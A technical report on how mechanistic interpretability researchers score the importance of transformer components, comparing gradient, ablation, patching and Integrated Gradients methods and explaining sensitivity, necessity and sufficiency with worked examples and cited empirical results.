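# What it means for a model component to be important: sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency

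## What does it mean to call a component important?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and change the internal parts of neural networks to learn how the networks compute their outputs. Much of this work is finding which parts matter for a given behaviour, such as recalling a fact or refusing a harmful request. To do this, researchers give each part a score, which they usually call its importance.

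Researchers can score a component's importance by taking a gradient, deleting the component, copying its value from one run of the model into another, or averaging over many combinations of components. These procedures measure different things, and a component that ranks near the top on one can score close to zero on another. A claim that a component is important is therefore incomplete without the method used to score it.

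In this report, a component is any internal part of a network that a researcher can intervene on. It may be a neuron, an attention head, the output of a layer, or a learned feature, which is a direction in the network's internal space that corresponds to some concept.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. For what happens after that, many researchers follow the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave. Every token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as its input, computes something from it, and adds the result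 back in. After $L$ layers the stream is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, $a_k$ is the output of the attention layer at depth $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer at the same depth.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds a linear function of that average to the stream at the current position. Heads are thus the parts that move information between positions. Textbooks usually describe the layer as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to giving each head its own matrix and adding up the outputs, so researchers can treat each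 head as a separate component. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector at that position into a larger one, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and projects the result back to the original size. The entries of the larger vector are the layer's neurons.

A component's activation is the value it takes on a particular input. For a neuron this is one number, and for a head it is a vector. A final matrix turns the last residual stream vector into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, with higher logits giving higher probabilities.

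The size of a component's own term in the stream's sum is an incomplete measure of its importance. Later components compute nonlinear functions of the stream, so changing an early term changes later terms too. Layer normalisation also rescales the stream before each layer uses it, by a factor that depends on all the terms together. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), omits this step from its equations because, for a fixed input, it only reweights the contributions. That is reasonable for describing a single run, but less so after an intervention changes the stream and therefore the scale.

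### Two runs and a baseline

A score needs a metric, a single number that represents the behaviour under study. Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a competent model continues with "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, pair it with "The Colosseum is in", where the answer is "Rome". A natural metric is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", which should be positive on the Eiffel Tower prompt and negative on the Colosseum prompt. Researchers call the run on the first prompt the clean run and the run on the second the corrupted run. Both runs use the same model with the same weights, so "corrupted" refers only to the change of prompt.

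The prompts are matched so closely because activations carry many kinds of information at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model processing "The Colosseum is in", which has to represent that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Two prompts that differ only in the landmark isolate the landmark, whereas pairing the English prompt with its Italian translation would isolate the language.

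A matched pair of prompts cannot reveal components that behave the same way on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Copying activations between these two runs identifies the components that deal with the person but misses those that establish that the answer should be a country, even though the model could hardly do without them.

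Some settings already provide pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses the preferred answer as the clean input and the dispreferred one as the corrupted input.

Other scores compare a component's presence with its absence. Later layers still need an input when the component is removed, so a researcher must choose a baseline, the value that replaces its activation. Common choices are zero, the component's average over a dataset, its value in a corrupted run, and random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. Suppose a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt and later layers depend on that constant. Setting the head's output to zero removes the constant along with anything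 specific to the prompt, whereas setting it to its average removes only what is specific to the prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, found that the choice of baseline varies greatly between studies and that the field has no consensus on best practice.

### Four choices behind every score

Barez and colleagues write the effect of an intervention on a set of components $S$, for a prompt $x$, as

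$$s(S,x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is the metric, and the subscript means that the value $\tilde h$ replaces the activations of $S$ while the remaining computation proceeds normally. They then average over the prompts that represent the behaviour. Someone has to make four choices before this expression has a value: the metric, the change to the component, the state of the rest of the model, and the prompts to average over. The same holds for scores that do not fit the formula exactly, such as gradients. A different choice on any of the four gives the answer to a different question.

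Whether a component appears important can depend on the metric. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Their explanation involves 26 attention heads, two of which make the right answer less likely. When Zhang and Nanda searched for the heads again by copying clean activations into corrupted runs, they found both of these opposing heads using the logit difference, but only one using the probability of the right answer. A probability that is already low cannot fall much further. The effect of a logit change on a token's probability also depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty.

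How important a component appears also depends on how researchers change it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), researchers tested a circuit, a subset of components proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour, by replacing the activations outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survived. The same circuit scored lower when the replacement activations came from other individual prompts than when they were dataset averages. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers replaced whole components, but not when they replaced single connections.

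People tend to forget to specify the state of the rest of the model, perhaps because leaving everything else alone doesn't seem like a choice. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), an early study of attention heads, used two states. In one experiment, the researchers set a single head to zero and left all the others working. In another, they kept a single head in a layer and removed the layer's other heads. A head whose work others duplicate can look worthless in the first experiment and valuable in the second. The paper qualifies its finding accordingly, describing most heads as redundant "given the rest of the model".

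The method of corrupting the prompt also changes this state. In a larger GPT-2 model, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean activations of several MLP layers to a corrupted run. The largest effect was two to five times as large when they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the landmark's vector as when they swapped in another landmark. They restored clean activations in both cases, and only the corrupted run that received them differed.

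An average over prompts can hide a lot of variation. A head that raises the metric by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact effects for each prompt in the John and Mary task on GPT-2 small. The effects varied widely even among prompts of the same type. The researchers conclude that importance is "not a fixed property of the component" but depends on the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt paired with it.

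Once all four choices are fixed, the effect on a given prompt is a definite quantity that anyone with the model can compute. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should name that quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, and the kind of intervention it is based on. Otherwise, different papers use words like "mechanism" and "circuit" for different quantities, and readers compare results that are not comparable.

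### Sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency

When people call a component important, they usually mean sensitivity, necessity or sufficiency. Sensitivity is how fast the metric changes when the component's activation changes by a very small amount. A component is necessary if the behaviour fails when someone removes it and runs the rest of the model. It is sufficient if the behaviour appears when someone adds it to a context that otherwise lacks it.

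A component can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary, as a lamp with two switches shows. If the switches are wired in series, the current must pass through both. When both are closed, opening either one turns the lamp off, so each switch is necessary. When both are open, closing only one leaves the lamp dark, so neither is sufficient. If the same switches are wired in parallel, each gives the current its own path. Opening one when both are closed then leaves the lamp lit, and closing one when both are open lights it, so each switch is sufficient and neither is necessary.

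Sensitivity is a separate property that measures how much a small change to a component changes the output. Pressing a closed switch too lightly to break the contact doesn't affect the lamp in either arrangement. All the switches therefore have zero sensitivity, including the two in series, either of which can turn off the lamp. If one of the series switches is replaced with a dimmer set halfway, a small turn of the dimmer changes the brightness.

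Transformers contain components arranged both in series and in parallel. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the series case to a later head that depends on an earlier one, and the parallel case to backup heads that can do the same job. They stress that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of methods for extracting learned features, explains that in a model with redundant pathways, a feature that the model uses can prove dispensable when removed. A low necessity score is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing.

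In a real model, necessity and sufficiency come in degrees. Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. Replacing one head's activation in the clean run might lower the difference to +1, which would make the head partly necessary. Supplying the head's clean activation to the corrupted run might raise the difference from −4 to −3, which would make the head weakly sufficient. Even a larger rise would not establish sufficiency by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a change that merely damages the model will also raise the difference in the corrupted run, because the damage lowers the "Rome" logit. Looking at the two logits separately shows whether the rise comes from a higher "Paris" logit or a lower "Rome" logit.

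The scores that researchers actually compute fall into five kinds:

- A gradient score measures how fast the metric begins to change as the component's activation moves away from its current value.
- An ablation score measures how much the metric changes when a baseline replaces the activation and everything downstream recomputes.
- A direct-effect score measures the part of a component's influence that reaches the output without passing through other components.
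- An activation patching score measures how much the metric changes when the component's activation from one run replaces its activation in another.
- A Shapley value measures how much the metric changes when the component joins a group of others, averaged over all the orders in which the components could be added.

### From input features to internal components

Most of these scores began as ways of explaining a prediction by its input. Early uses were mostly in image recognition, to find which pixels led a network to its label. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares the older methods with the newer ones and finds the same few techniques in both. Covering part of an image with a grey square and observing the prediction corresponds to patching or ablating a component. The gradient of the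 output with respect to a pixel corresponds to the gradient with respect to an activation. SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among input features by their Shapley values, corresponds to the method that *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies to individual neurons and filters in image networks.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) extends Integrated Gradients from pixels to hidden neurons. Integrated Gradients moves the input in small steps from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image and adds up the gradients along the way. The paper uses the chain rule to split each pixel's total into the portions that flow through each hidden neuron, and calls a neuron's portion its conductance. The conductances within any one hidden layer add up to the difference between the predictions for the image and the baseline.

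*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) scores attention heads in language models with a gradient-based measure that dates back to work from 2016 and 2019, and describes it as the model's expected sensitivity to the head. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda later used gradients as a fast approximation to activation patching. A gradient may accurately measure sensitivity but wrongly estimate the effect of a larger intervention.

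Activation patching also derives from causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for dividing the effect of a cause into a direct part and a part that passes through an intermediate variable. Work on pixels had seldom needed this division. No pixel is computed from another, so greying out one leaves the rest unchanged. But changing an attention head in an early layer changes the input of every later layer, and some of those layers may respond in ways that strengthen or cancel the original change.

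## What does a gradient score say about a component?

The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation takes the responses of all later components into account, but only for a very small change. Let $M(a)$ be the metric as a function of one component's activation $a$, with the prompt and the weights fixed and everything downstream free to recompute. For a neuron, the gradient is the ordinary derivative

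$$g = \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right|_{a=a(x)}$$

where $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on prompt $x$. If $g$ is 3, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the metric by about 0.03. A head's activation is a vector, so its gradient is a vector too, with one rate for each entry. A small step $\delta$ in any direction then changes the metric by about $g \cdot \delta$.

The gradient therefore measures sensitivity directly, but only at one point. On another prompt, the component's activation and the state of the later layers are different, so the gradient may differ too. Even on the same prompt, the gradient at the current activation does not determine how the metric changes for activations further away, and it gives no information about how far the current activation is from zero or any other baseline.

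Raw gradients are also hard to compare between components. Multiplying a neuron's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the model's output unchanged but reduces the neuron's gradient to a tenth of its old size. Anyone who ranks components by raw gradient is assuming that a one-unit change means the same thing for each of them.

### From a rate to an estimated change

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes local methods, which describe how the output responds to infinitesimally small changes, from global methods, which describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline. Its example is a model that predicts future capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an investor deciding where to put the next euro can use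 them to see that it would add far more to the predicted capital in the second investment. But if the investor has already put 10,000 euros into the first and 100 into the second, the first contributes 10,500 euros and the second only 1,000. Explaining where the capital came from requires these contributions rather than the gradients.

Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested turns the rates into contributions. The same step for a component gives a score called gradient times activation:

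$$a \cdot g \approx M(a) - M(0)$$

This estimates how much the metric would fall if someone set the activation to zero. Attribution patching, the fast approximation to activation patching that Nanda proposed, replaces the distance to zero with the distance between two runs:

$$(a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot g_{\text{clean}} \approx M(a_{\text{corrupted}}) - M(a_{\text{clean}})$$

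The right-hand side is the effect of patching the corrupted activation into the clean run. To estimate the effect of patching the clean activation into the corrupted run, a researcher takes the gradient in the corrupted run and reverses the difference. Each score is a slope multiplied by a distance, so it is exact if the metric is linear between the two activations.

Attribution patching is attractive because it is fast. Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt in *AtP*. Attribution patching needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients at once. Nanda estimated that, for the largest GPT-2 model and a 100-token prompt, attribution patching would score every head at every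 position about 30,000 times faster than exact patching.

### A silent neuron and a saturated neuron

Suppose a neuron with activation $a$ affects the metric through $y = 5a$, and $a = 0$ on the current prompt. The gradient is 5, so the metric would rise quickly if something activated the neuron. But the neuron contributes nothing on this prompt. Its activation is already 0, so ablating it to zero has no effect.

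Suppose a neuron affects the metric through $y = \min(1, 2a)$, and $a = 1$ on the current prompt. The output reaches its ceiling at $a = 0.5$, so a small change to $a$ in either direction has no effect and the gradient is 0. Setting the neuron to zero lowers $y$ from 1 to 0, an ablation effect of 1, so the metric depends on the neuron being active even though its exact level above 0.5 doesn't matter.

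Both situations are common in language models. Kramár and colleagues note that most learned features are inactive on any given token, which makes them silent in this sense. Saturation occurs in attention because softmax flattens when nearly all of a head's weight is on one position. The derivative of a position's attention weight $\alpha$ with respect to its score is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, or about 0.001 when $\alpha$ is 0.001. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that such a weight becomes large only once the score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is roughly 7 here. A large enough patch can therefore redirect the head even though the gradient is tiny.

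Multiplying the gradient by the activation helps with only one of the two neurons. For the silent neuron, the product is $5 \times 0 = 0$, which matches ablation. For the saturated neuron, it is $0 \times 1 = 0$, which misses the whole effect. Taking the saturated neuron's gradient at $a = 0$ instead overestimates the effect. The slope there is 2, so the estimated effect of raising the activation to 1 is 2, twice the true value.

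### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a nearly identical saturated function to argue against plain gradients. They said that gradients lack "sensitivity", by which they meant that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the prediction also differs, that feature must get a nonzero score. A gradient can break this rule because it measures sensitivity in a different sense, the response to a very small change.

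Their remedy was Integrated Gradients. Applied to one component with baseline $a_0$, it is

$$\mathrm{IG}(a) = (a - a_0) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla M\big(a_0 + t\,(a - a_0)\big)\, dt$$

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual activation. For the saturated neuron with a baseline of zero, the slope is 2 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average slope is therefore 1, and multiplying it by the distance of 1 gives a score of 1, the same as the ablation effect.

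When only one component changes and the metric's other inputs stay fixed, Integrated Gradients equals the effect of replacing the component's activation with the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up a function's slopes between two points gives the difference between its values at those points, whatever its shape. The score therefore measures how much of the metric depends on the component being at its actual value instead of at the baseline, rather than how the metric responds to a small change.

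| Score | Silent neuron | Saturated neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0 | 1 |
| Zero-ablation effect | 0 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients scores can differ from ablation effects when several components change together. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an actual value of $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always smaller, so it gets the entire score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. But setting either one to zero alone lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, so each has an ablation effect of 1. The results differ because Integrated Gradients divides the total change in output among the components, while each ablation measures the effect of removing one component.

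*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a popular method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. The method averages gradients at several points on the line between the corrupted and clean inputs and scores all the components at once. Moving the input changes many activations together, so a component's score may not equal the effect of patching it alone.

### A bad estimate or a different question

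Gradients can disagree with ablations without being unreliable, as the two neurons show, though people often treat the disagreement as evidence of unreliability.

For the saturated neuron, gradient times activation estimates the ablation effect as 0, but the actual effect is 1. A better approximation, such as averaging the gradient over more points, can fix this.

The silent neuron has a gradient of 5 and an ablation effect of 0. Both numbers are exact, but the gradient measures how the output responds to a slight rise in the activation, while ablation measures the effect of setting the activation to zero. The function is a straight line, so the difference is not an approximation error that a better method could remove. The saturated neuron's raw gradient of 0 is also correct as a sensitivity. The error arises only when someone multiplies it by a distance and presents the result as an estimate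 of the effect of removing the neuron.

The same distinction appears in work on input features. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) trained a network on a regression problem in which three variables had linear effects. It reports that plain gradients were close to 1 for all three, and concludes that they indicate sensitivity and are unsuitable for stating what each variable contributed to a particular prediction. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing the two kinds of score separately because they capture different aspects of a function.

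A list with one score per input cannot always both reflect the local slopes and add up to the output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves this by counting. A linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ slopes and a constant, which makes $D + 1$ numbers, but the list has room for only $D$. Integrated Gradients produces scores with the right total, but they may not reflect the local slopes.

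### How closely gradient scores match patching

Researchers can measure how accurately gradients estimate patching effects. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching with actual patching on fourteen combinations of model and task, using models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token. For each combination, they averaged the absolute estimation errors for the five components with the largest true effects, then divided that average by the range of the true effects.

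On the John and Mary task, the error was between 15% and 22% in five models. On factual recall, it was between 42% and 69%. Zhang and Wang also corrupted the prompts differently, swapping names in the John and Mary prompts but putting a random token into the factual ones, which may have moved the activations further. Averaging the gradient over ten points along each head's path cut the error on the John and Mary task from 18% to 3% in GPT-2 small. On factual recall in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it only cut the error from 52% to 41%. This is odd, since the exact average should reproduce the patching effect. Zhang and Wang's own correction, which also uses second derivatives, left almost the same error, so using too few points may not be the whole explanation.

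The rankings agreed somewhat better than the sizes. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 19 of the top 20 heads. It missed head 11 in layer 4, which helps detect that a name has occurred before. Patching ranked this head 7th, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

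The type of component also matters. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on 100 pairs of John and Mary prompts in eight models and computed the Pearson correlation between the results. They also tested relevance patching, their replacement for attribution patching. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Attention outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, relevance patching |
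|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.910 | 0.952 |

Attribution patching worked well for attention outputs in most of the models but poorly for many MLP outputs. Nanda had seen a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, where the approximation was good for individual heads but bad for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream. He suggested that a linear approximation works best when the patch is small relative to the rest of the stream.

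Relevance patching keeps the difference between the two activations but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from a modified backward pass. At a nonlinearity, for instance, the coefficient is the output divided by the input instead of the slope. For the saturated neuron, this gives $1/1 = 1$, which is the correct ablation effect. But the coefficient is no longer a derivative, so although the method matches patching better, it doesn't measure sensitivity.

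Agreement can also vary a lot between models of the same kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, where it was not statistically significant. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that the approximation will work on another.

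Some uses of gradient scores can tolerate large errors in the estimated size of an effect. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter, ranking components by their estimated effects and then patching the highest-ranked ones exactly. On Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, this found the components with the largest effects with less compute than the other methods they tried. Exact patching reveals overestimates among the components it checks, but it cannot recover components that the gradient ranked too low to be checked. Many of the missed components were the vectors that attention heads use to compute their attention weights, and saturation was a main cause. To fix this, the researchers recomputed the attention weights exactly and used gradients only for the later steps.

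A few exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt many components' errors have the same sign. They patched a small sample of neurons, took the median error, and added it to the remaining estimates. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

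### When sensitivity is the quantity wanted

A gradient is the natural score when the actual intervention is a small change. One case is steering, in which researchers add a vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For small $\alpha$, the metric changes by about $\alpha\, g \cdot v$. Adding 0.1 to the silent neuron's activation raises $y$ by 0.5, as the gradient of 5 predicts. Ablation would not reveal this, because the neuron's ablation effect is 0. Kramár and colleagues suggest using gradients this way to search for learned features that would have a large effect if activated.

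*First-Order Steering* (2026) uses a derivative to build a steering vector. It starts with adapters, small sets of extra weights trained to produce a behaviour, and computes how fast a layer's activations change as an adapter's strength begins to rise from zero. The average of that rate over a dataset is the vector to add to the activations. This first-order approximation requires the second derivatives to be small.

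How far a gradient can be trusted depends on the size of the step. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives the effect of a small shift $\Delta h$ in the input to an MLP layer with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and nonlinearity $\phi$:

$$\Delta y \approx W_2\, \mathrm{Diag}\big(\phi'(W_1 h)\big)\, W_1\, \Delta h$$

For small shifts, the error in this linear estimate grows roughly with the square of the shift, so halving the shift cuts the error to about a quarter. A single gradient may not be accurate enough for stronger steering. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how steering makes models refuse requests, averages the gradients at increasing steering strengths between the unsteered model and the fully steered one. This is Integrated Gradients with the unsteered model as the baseline.

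Small weight updates work the same way, except that the relevant gradient is with respect to the weight. This gradient can differ sharply from the gradient with respect to the activation. If the silent neuron's function is $y = wa$, with outgoing weight $w = 5$ and activation $a = 0$, then the derivative with respect to the activation is $w = 5$, and the derivative with respect to the weight is $a = 0$. A small change to the activation therefore changes the output on this prompt, but a small change to the weight does not.

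## What does removing a component show?

A gradient describes a very small change to a component, whereas ablation replaces its activation with a baseline and lets everything downstream recompute. If $M(a)$ is again the metric as a function of the component's activation, the ablation effect on prompt $x$ is

$$E(x) = M\big(a(x)\big) - M(b)$$

where $a(x)$ is the normal activation and $b$ is the baseline.

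A large positive effect shows that the component is necessary under the conditions tested. The behaviour weakens in this model, on these prompts, when this baseline replaces the component's activation and every other component is still in place.

Researchers also need to check that an ablation removes the component they intended. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined existing code that ablated a head by zeroing a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output. The layer's output matrix has already mixed the heads together at that point, so every head can contribute to the slice. Huang compared this method with zeroing the head's own result before the mixing, on a task in which GPT-2 small repeats a sequence of words. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the methods' lists of the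 five most important heads did not overlap.

### What each baseline takes away

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out that zero ablation removes both a component's average activation and its deviation from that average on the current prompt, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

Suppose a component with activation $a$ affects the metric through $y = 3a$, and $a$ is 10 on the target prompt and 9 on average. Zero ablation lowers $y$ from 30 to 0, an effect of 30. Mean ablation lowers it from 30 to 27, an effect of 3. Both numbers are correct. The component contributes 30 to the metric on this prompt, which is 3 more than its average contribution of 27.

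If the component is instead fixed at 10 on every prompt, zero ablation still gives 30, but mean ablation gives 0, because the component carries no information about the prompt.

Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value on another prompt, drawn at random. Patching in an activation from a matched corrupted prompt is a special case. In the first example, the effect is 9 if the other prompt's activation is 7, and −3 if it is 11. Over many draws the effect averages 3, as with mean ablation, because $y$ is linear in $a$. Resampling appears more damaging than mean ablation on a metric that counts any change in the output as damage. The average squared change in $y$ is twice as large, because both the original activation and its replacement vary between prompts.

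All three baselines can add damage of their own. Zero may be far from any value the component normally takes, and later layers may respond to it in ways that training never shaped. The average can be just as unusual. A neuron that is 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half averages 0, a value it never takes. A resampled activation is always a value the component actually takes, but it may contradict what the other components represent about the current prompt. The John and Mary prompts, for example, come in several sentence structures, so the resampled activation at a given position may come from a different word.

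Li and Janson use "deletion" for the loss of information and "spoofing" for the insertion of misleading information. They imagine a classifier that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is deleted, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the component's activation is replaced with its activation on the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the information about the true input, so the difference in loss comes entirely from spoofing.

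### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to keep spoofing as low as possible. It replaces the activation with the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest, on average, to those of the intact model:

$$b^* = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[ D\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{[S \leftarrow b]})\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. There is no formula for $b^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. For $y = 3a$, with squared error in place of $D$, the best constant is the mean, 9. The mean and the best constant differ when later layers respond nonlinearly.

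The constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the current one. Li and Janson prove that every other baseline that carries no such information does at least as much damage on average. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they can't do less damage than the best constant. Resampling averages the damage over many constants, and that average can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Li and Janson conclude that any extra damage from the other baselines is spoofing.

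They tested this on the John and Mary task by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in turn, and measured loss as the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. They compared the results with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names. They consider counterfactual ablation the best of the older methods at isolating the effect of deletion, because the two prompts are almost identical.

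| Baseline | Average loss added | Optimal effect as a share of this one, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

On this reading, most of what zero, mean and resample ablation measured for a typical component was disruption rather than lost information. But optimal ablation has the smallest effect by construction, so its low numbers alone can't show that it is the most accurate. Its high rank correlation with counterfactual ablation is better evidence, since the optimisation didn't force the two to agree, though counterfactual ablation isn't a ground truth.

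Li and Janson also acknowledge that there may be no neutral constant for a component that normally carries strong and exact information, in which case some spoofing will remain. When the method removes everything outside a circuit, the fitted constants may also activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

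### How much the choice of baseline matters

The worked example suggests that zero and mean ablation should agree when a component's average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this pattern from ablating the 1% of units most associated with each of a range of grammatical phenomena. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations were nearly zero, the accuracy drops from the two baselines had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Researchers have done much of their ablation work on GPT-2, so they may have seen more disagreement between the two baselines than they would in a newer model.

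Zero and mean ablation also agree fairly well on groups of components with large effects. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* removed whole circuits from five models on six tasks and found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranks the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small highest for factual recall, whether the replacement is zero, the mean or an activation from another prompt.

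The baseline matters more when researchers compare methods for finding important components. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used attribution patching with three baselines to find circuits. They scored each circuit by how far its behaviour was from the full model's, so 0 was the best score. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, the score was 0.03 with counterfactual activations, 0.29 with the mean and 0.30 with optimal constants. In a small Qwen model, the scores were much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 respectively.

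This is weak evidence against optimal ablation. The benchmark scored all circuits using counterfactual ablation, which, as Mueller and colleagues point out, favoured circuits found with the same method. They also fitted the constants separately from the circuit search, whereas Li and Janson optimise the two together. Changing the scoring baseline can hurt other methods too. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient methods that did well when the test replaced activations with those from another prompt did much less well when it replaced them with zeros.

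### When removal helps

An ablation effect is negative when removing the component raises the metric. If the metric is $3a - 2c$, with $a = 10$ and $c = 4$, removing the second component by setting $c$ to zero raises the metric from 22 to 30, so the effect is −8. The two opposing heads that Wang and colleagues found in the John and Mary task work against the right answer in the same way.

Opposition of this kind seems to be common. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) added up the contributions of neurons and attention channels to the logit of the predicted token in eighteen models. The negative contributions came to a median of seven times the net total. These are contributions to the output rather than ablation effects, but they show how much cancellation occurs in a single prediction.

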